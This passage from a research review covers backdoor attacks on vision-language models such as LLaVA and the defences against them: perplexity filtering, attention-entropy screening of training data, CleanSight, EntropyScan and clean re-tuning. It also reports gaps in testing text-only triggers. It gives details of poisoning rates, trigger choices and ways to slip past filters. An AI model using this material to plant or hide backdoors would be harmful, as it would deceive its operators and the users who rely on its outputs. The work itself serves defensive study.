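If each of the 12 tokens in an ordinary question has a probability of 0.1, the question's perplexity is 10. Adding a rare word of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001, raises the perplexity to about 40. In a prompt of 200 ordinary tokens, the same word raises it only to about 11, so a filter has to score short stretches of text separately.

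Such a filter would probably catch "BadMagic" and strings of rare symbols, but it would also flag product codes, foreign names and spelling mistakes. An attacker can avoid it by choosing an ordinary word, such as the "flower" trigger in the attack on CLIP. Wang and colleagues mention perplexity filters as an obstacle to text triggers but do not test one. *BackdoorVLM*, which has the widest comparison of trigger types in VLMs, does not test defences, so the effect of word filtering on the ASR of its text triggers is unknown.

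### Screening training data by attention

A developer can also try to remove poisoned examples before the final tuning. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Believe Your Eyes. It relies on attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step. In a backdoored model, a trigger patch tends to draw most of the attention the model gives to the picture.

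The developer first tunes the model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor. For each training example, the method then takes the attention from the first step of the answer to the image tokens, scales it to add up to 1, and calculates its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \ln a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the share of attention on image token $t$. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so evenly spread attention has an entropy of $\ln 576$, or about 6.4. If half the attention falls on one token and the rest is spread evenly, the entropy drops to about 3.9. The method finds layers where the training examples form two distinct groups, averages the entropy over those layers and discards the group with the lower values. The developer then tunes a fresh model on the remaining examples.

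The tests used a small black square in the centre of the picture and a poisoning rate of 10%. Cleaning reduced the ASR on LLaVA-1.5 from between 82.8% and 99.9% on four datasets to at most 1.4%. On InternVL2.5, the ASR fell to between 6.9% and 12.4%. Moving the square or using a checkerboard pattern made little difference to the ASR after cleaning.

This success may depend on how many poisoned examples the trigger needs. In the LLaVA test on Flickr30k, a captioning dataset, 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. The method found 80.3% of them, leaving about 197 in the data, and the final ASR was only 1.4%. When Rong and colleagues instead discarded a fifth of the data at random, which would leave about 800 poisoned examples, the ASR was 81.5%. In this setup, the black square evidently needs more than about 200 poisoned examples to work well, much as the noise square did in the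 benchmark.

A rare word triggers the backdoor nearly every time with 200 poisoned examples. A filter that misses a fifth of the poisoned examples could therefore stop a backdoor triggered by a small square in the image but leave a text backdoor intact. The comparison is rough because the examples the filter misses may have weaker triggers than the rest, and because the two studies trained their models differently.

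A text trigger might also escape the method. A model that refuses because of a word doesn't have to focus on one part of the picture, so its image attention may look normal. The method can't work if no layer shows two distinct groups. A faint overlay could also be hard to detect, because the benchmark's attention maps for the Hello Kitty trigger were spread out. Rong and colleagues tested neither kind of trigger.

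### Purifying inputs during use

CleanSight, a method by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, cleans each input while the model processes it and leaves the model itself unchanged. It is based on an experiment with an image backdoor in LLaVA. Altering the pixels barely lowered the ASR, but making the model spread its attention evenly across the image disabled the backdoor, even though the trigger was still in the picture.

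CleanSight first decides whether an input is suspicious. In several middle layers, it calculates the following ratio for each attention head, where $a_j$ is the attention on token $j$ from the step that is about to produce output:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} a_j}$$

An image trigger tends to raise this ratio because it draws attention away from the instruction. The operator collects the ratios for about 200 clean inputs and flags any new input whose ratios deviate from this clean set more than 99% of the clean inputs do. On a flagged input, CleanSight finds the image tokens that receive unusually high attention and hides them from all later layers.

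Across six attacks and four datasets, CleanSight lowered the ASR from at least 92.1% to at most 4.7%. ZIP, which blurs the picture and then restores it with an image generator, left the ASR between 2.0% and 99.2%. In the supplement's tests on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, CleanSight lowered the ASR from 100% to 0% for all three triggers. The supplement also covers attackers who know about CleanSight and train the model to keep its attention looking normal, and the ASR after cleaning was still at most 7.4%.

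The paper describes ordinary performance as almost unchanged, which is true in many of the tests but not all. On Flickr8k, another captioning dataset, the VLOOD-backdoored model's caption score fell from 104.2 to 85.9. On question answering, the other five attacks changed accuracy by between −6.1 and +1.3 points. The undefended VLOOD accuracies for the two question sets differ greatly from the neighbouring figures but would fit well if swapped, so they may be misprints.

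False alarms are one source of these losses. In the standard setup, CleanSight flagged between 2% and 5% of clean inputs. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger and the false alarm rate is 4%, CleanSight will raise about 400 false alarms for every real trigger. The model still answers flagged inputs, but false alarms reduce its accuracy on them somewhat.

All six attacks place the trigger in the image. A trigger word would probably shift attention towards the prompt and lower the ratio. The detector responds to both unusually high and unusually low ratios, so it might still flag the input. But hiding image tokens would not remove the word, so the backdoor would presumably still activate.

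For combined triggers, a defence's effect should depend on whether the model uses both halves of the trigger. If the text dominates, cleaning the image has no effect. A true two-part backdoor is easier to stop because removing either half is enough. For VL-Trojan's fixed refusal on LLaVA-1.5, trained with negatives, completely removing the image half should lower the attack success rate from 98.8% to about 9%, the rate with the text alone.

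### Checking a finished model

An organisation that downloads a tuned model may never see its training data. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, propose a check that needs neither the data nor the trigger. It compares the suspect model with the official release of the same model on 200 clean pictures. For each picture, it measures how concentrated the image attention is in the first layer of the language backbone:

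$$H_2 = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of image attention on token $j$. The method scores each picture by how far its value lies from the official model's typical value. It then uses AUC to measure how well these scores separate the two models, and flags the suspect model as backdoored if the AUC is 0.8 or more.

The team tested 96 backdoored models and 96 models tuned the same way on clean data. The check found 97.3% of the backdoored models and raised no false alarms. The clean-tuned models are a valuable control because any tuning changes a model's attention somewhat. But with only 96 of them, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

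Weak backdoors were harder to find. When Shadowcast poisoned 0.14% of the data, its ASR was 16.2% and the AUC averaged 0.77, below the threshold. Ge and colleagues' method detected VL-Trojan, the only combined trigger tested, perfectly in every case, but so did a much simpler clustering method, so this was not a demanding test. They did not test a text-only trigger. Their method doesn't need the trigger to be present, so it could in principle detect a text backdoor if planting one also disturbs the first layer's attention to images.

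Testers can also search for the trigger itself by looking for a change that makes the model give the same output for many different inputs. A search that changes only the text or only the image is likely to miss a two-part backdoor, because neither half of the trigger has much effect alone. TIJO, a method from 2023, therefore searches for both halves together.

Further tuning on clean data may remove an existing backdoor. Ni and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with the football trigger. The ASR generally fell as they added clean examples and was close to zero with 3,000. They consider this impractical for a car company that buys its model from someone else, because it takes almost as much work as tuning a clean model from the start.

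### The trigger missing from most tests

The table lists the published results, with changes in clean utility in accuracy points for question answering and CIDEr points for captions.

| Defence | Stage | Triggers tested | ASR before → after (%) | Change in clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe Your Eyes, LLaVA-1.5 | Training data | Image patches | 82.8–99.9 → 0.0–1.4 | −2.1 to +2.9 |
| Believe Your Eyes, InternVL2.5 | Training data | Image patches | 76.6–99.8 → 6.9–12.4 | −1.4 to +0.9 |
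| CleanSight | During use | Six image attacks | 92.1–100 → 0.0–4.7 | Answers −6.1 to +1.3 (without VLOOD), captions −18.3 to 0.0 |
| ZIP | During use | Same six image attacks | 92.1–100 → 2.0–99.2 | Answers −36.7 to 0.0 (without VLOOD), captions −12.5 to −2.5 |
| Further tuning on clean data | After delivery | Football in the scene | 65.2–70.5 → near 0 | Not reported |
| EntropyScan | Before deployment | Image and combined | Finds 97.3% of backdoored models | None, since the model is unchanged |

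None of these tests includes a text-only trigger. SRD, another recent defence that Ge and colleagues describe, also alters the input picture. Wei and colleagues, however, tested their repair method on image, text and combined triggers. In this small sample of work on defences, the trigger that is easiest to plant during LLaVA's usual tuning is the least tested.

The published attacks may explain the gap. *BackdoorVLM* lists ten attacks designed for VLMs, of which seven use image triggers, three use combined triggers and none uses text alone. Teams that choose their tests from this list will end up with image triggers. Another reason in CleanSight's case is that most of its tests tune only the projector, where a text trigger would be hard to plant. But the team also tested LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, and could have included a rare-word trigger there.

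### Text backdoors that pictures can activate

*Under the Skin* (Wang et al., October 2026) reports that attackers who train a model on one kind of trigger, text or image, don't always have to use that kind to activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors through text alone in 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, then tried to activate them with altered pictures and ordinary prompts.

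They measure success relative to the original text trigger. A score of 0 means the altered picture activates the backdoor no more often than an ordinary one, and a score of 1 means it works as well as the trigger word. Most scores were above 0, and several were above 1. In a separate test with limited computing, they found working pictures for five of eight models.

"Most scores above 0" is a weak test of success, because even a slight rise counts. The five successes also varied widely. The method worked for all 100 photographs on one 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, but for only 4 of 100 on two other models. The attacker also needs the model's weights and the original trigger, which rules out most third parties unless the model is public and the person who planted the backdoor helps them.

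Even so, the result weakens any defence that filters only prompts. The prompt in such an attack is an ordinary question with no odd words, so a perplexity filter would let it through. Screening the training pictures would not help either, because the attacker never altered any. If an attacker has the necessary access, someone who controls only the pictures could activate an easily planted text backdoor. Removing the backdoor from the model would block both text and image triggers, whereas each input filter blocks only one.

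Wang and colleagues suggest that models may be more resistant if they keep image and text more separate by feeding the image in through extra attention layers. Their evidence is preliminary, and they note that such designs may perform less well.

### Priorities for defence

Data curators should first search for repeated responses, which can expose poisoned examples whatever the trigger, and then for words tied to those responses. Attention screening is also a reasonable check for image patches. The text searches work poorly when the attacker varies the wording. In BadVLMDriver, for example, a language model rewrote each answer to suit its picture, so the poisoned examples shared an action but no fixed sentence.

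For model testers, the most urgent additions are a text-only trigger in every defence evaluation and separate tests of each half of a combined trigger. Testers who receive a finished model can also compare its weights with the official release. The CleanSight paper points out that this exposes any change to parts that should have stayed frozen. If only the projector has changed, leaving the language backbone intact, a text backdoor is very unlikely. The comparison is of little use for models tuned in LLaVA's usual way, because that tuning legitimately changes the whole backbone.

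Operators should first consider who controls each input. If their own software writes the prompt and strangers supply the pictures, they should prioritise image defences such as CleanSight, although these require access to the model's internal attention. If users type freely, a word filter is easy to add but will miss triggers made of ordinary words. Where the model's advice leads to an action, an independent check on that action works regardless of the trigger. For example, a car's planning module can block acceleration towards a pedestrian whatever the VLM recommends. No comparable check exists for a false caption that reads like a true one.
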